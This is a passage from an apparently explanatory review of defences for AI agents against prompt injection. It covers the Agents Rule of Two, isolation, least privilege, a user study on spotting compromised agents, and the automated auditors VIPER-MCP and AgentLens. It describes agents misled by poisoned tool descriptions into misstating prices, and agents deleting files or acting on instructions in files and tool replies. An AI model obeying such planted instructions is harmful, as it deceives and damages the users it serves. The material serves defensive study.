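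However, labels tend to spread. Once an agent has read an issue filed by a stranger, much of what it writes afterwards depends on that issue and carries its label. A strict policy may then block most of the agent's useful actions, while a policy lenient enough to allow them may also allow the attack. Somebody has to decide which sources to trust and which actions matter, and the software will enforce those decisions even if they are wrong.

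Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, limits an agent to at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule can be applied without a special interpreter. It draws on Willison's "lethal trifecta" but widens the third part, sending information out, to include changing anything.

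The three agents in Comment and Control all broke this rule, and a maintainer could have seen that from a description of the job without reading any code. The rule is therefore a useful check before installing an agent, but following it does not guarantee safety. An agent with no private data can still delete a project's files on a stranger's instructions, so two properties may be enough for serious harm. Sessions can also leak into each other, as they did when both stages of OpenAI's Codex workflow used one folder. And many of the jobs people most want to delegate, such as answering email, need all three properties, so for those the rule relies on a person's approval.

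### Isolation and least privilege

Isolation limits what an attacker can reach when something goes wrong. If a programmer had run Anthropic's Git server in a container holding a single repository, the missing path check would have exposed little besides that repository. Isolation doesn't depend on detecting the attack or identifying the flawed tool, so it also helps against flaws that nobody has found yet.

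The evidence for isolation comes mainly from incidents and their repairs, such as OpenAI's decision to run the two Codex stages as separate jobs. The container is also another component that has to be trusted, and OpenClaw passed settings to its own containers without checking them. Isolation does little to limit authority that the agent legitimately holds. If a container holds a project's token, a misled agent can use that token wherever the network allows.

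Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. This is fairly easy for an agent that labels new issues, because its maintainer can remove every tool except the one that adds labels. It is harder for a general assistant, whose needs change with each request. Progent, another of the defences in AutoDojo, sets which calls to allow based on the user's request and updates its policy as the agent works. It reduced performance by at most 7 percentage points on the main tasks. On the open-ended ones, GPT-4o-mini went from completing 28 of 60 to 4, and the adaptive attacker still succeeded in 12.7 per cent of cases. A fixed policy for a narrow job is likely to do better than one that software infers from a broad request.

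### Can users catch what the software misses?

Several of these designs rely on a person to decide when the software can't. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice that an agent has been compromised. They recruited 303 adults online, most of them frequent users of AI with university degrees. Each spent about 40 minutes completing three of nine tasks, which included choosing a job candidate, answering email and planning a trip. In every task, an attack had already misled the agent. In the trip task, for instance, a poisoned tool description made it overstate a competitor's price.

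Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. Afterwards, Li and colleagues asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | Noticed something wrong |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task when output looked suspicious | 25.0% |

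The 8.6 per cent result applies only to participants who saw the single notice, though the abstract gives it as the result for all participants. Only 2.7 per cent correctly identified the attack. Technical experts did no better than other participants, and did slightly worse with the single notice (6.8 against 9.6 per cent). Warnings could also backfire. Many people who missed the attack said they trusted the agent more afterwards, and some took the alerts as a sign that the system was well protected.

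The size of the differences is uncertain. The paper's text describes three groups of about 100 people, but its tables give 183, 60 and 60. With groups of 60, the gap between the reminder and the alert could easily be due to chance. Another table shows that 85 participants, 28 per cent of the total, noticed an attack, so the lower percentages may refer to tasks instead of people.

Participants in the study had to find a problem somewhere in an agent's work, whereas an approval screen can show a single action, such as one email and its recipient. The results for individual tasks suggest that this difference matters. The interrupting alert raised the share of participants who noticed the problem from 9.8 to 50 per cent in a web search task, where the answer was easy to check, but only from 7.9 to 15 per cent in the trip task, where checking took more work.

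Approval therefore seems most useful when requests are rare and show exactly what will happen. A programmer who must approve every file the agent reads will soon stop reading the requests, and even a careful one can't judge a command that the screen shows only in part. Software that tracks where values come from could help by asking for approval only when, say, an email address came from a stranger's document.

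### Finding the flaws by machine

Automated auditing tries to find flaws in agents before attackers do, without changing how the agents are designed. Sun and colleagues built VIPER-MCP to trace a tool's arguments through a server's code to sensitive operations, namely running a command, requesting a web address and opening a file. If it finds a route with no adequate check, it identifies the tool where the route starts, runs the server in isolation and has an agent call that tool. It reports a flaw only if the call produces a visible effect, which removes most of the false alarms that made command injection so hard to count in the registry census.

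VIPER-MCP found 106 previously unknown flaws in 39,884 repositories, and 67 had received CVE numbers by the time of the paper. A full check took about 15 minutes per server. In a test on 130 servers with known flaws, it found 120 and raised no false alarms on another 130 servers that two experts had judged clean. But 67 of the vulnerable servers were included because VIPER-MCP had found their flaws earlier. If it found all of those again, it missed 10 of the other 63, or 16 per cent, about twice the 7.7 per cent miss rate that the paper reports.

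It also doesn't check for several important kinds of flaw, including missing logins (the largest class in the census), SQL injection and mistakes in a program's logic. It handles only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and it can't test a server that needs an outside service to start. The count of 106 flaws therefore can't be used to estimate how many servers are safe.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, audited whole agents instead of tool servers. Their program draws a graph of an agent's parts and how data and control pass between them, then marks known weaknesses and existing defences on it. It looks for paths from outside input to a sensitive operation and tests each one in a conversation of up to five turns. This lets it find flaws that depend on several parts, like the chain in OpenClaw.

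AgentLens confirmed 44 flaws in five programming agents, in about 40 minutes per agent, and 12 have CVE numbers. Nobody knows how many flaws it missed in those agents. On a set of 20 known flaws in OpenClaw, it found 15, while the same language model alone found at most two. Some of these flaws may have been in the model's training data, but the model found so few without the graph that this suggests much of the improvement comes from the graph.

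Half of the 12 CVEs are classed as code injection, and several of those describe an agent following instructions in a file or a tool's reply. Other vendors have declined to call this behavior a vulnerability.

An audit gives maintainers a list of flaws, and they still have to fix each one. The list is more useful if they also look for what the flaws have in common. Finding ten file-path flaws in one project is a good reason to write a shared function for opening files, and maintainers can then use the audit to check that every tool calls it. Neglected servers have nobody to do that work, and attackers can audit them the same way.
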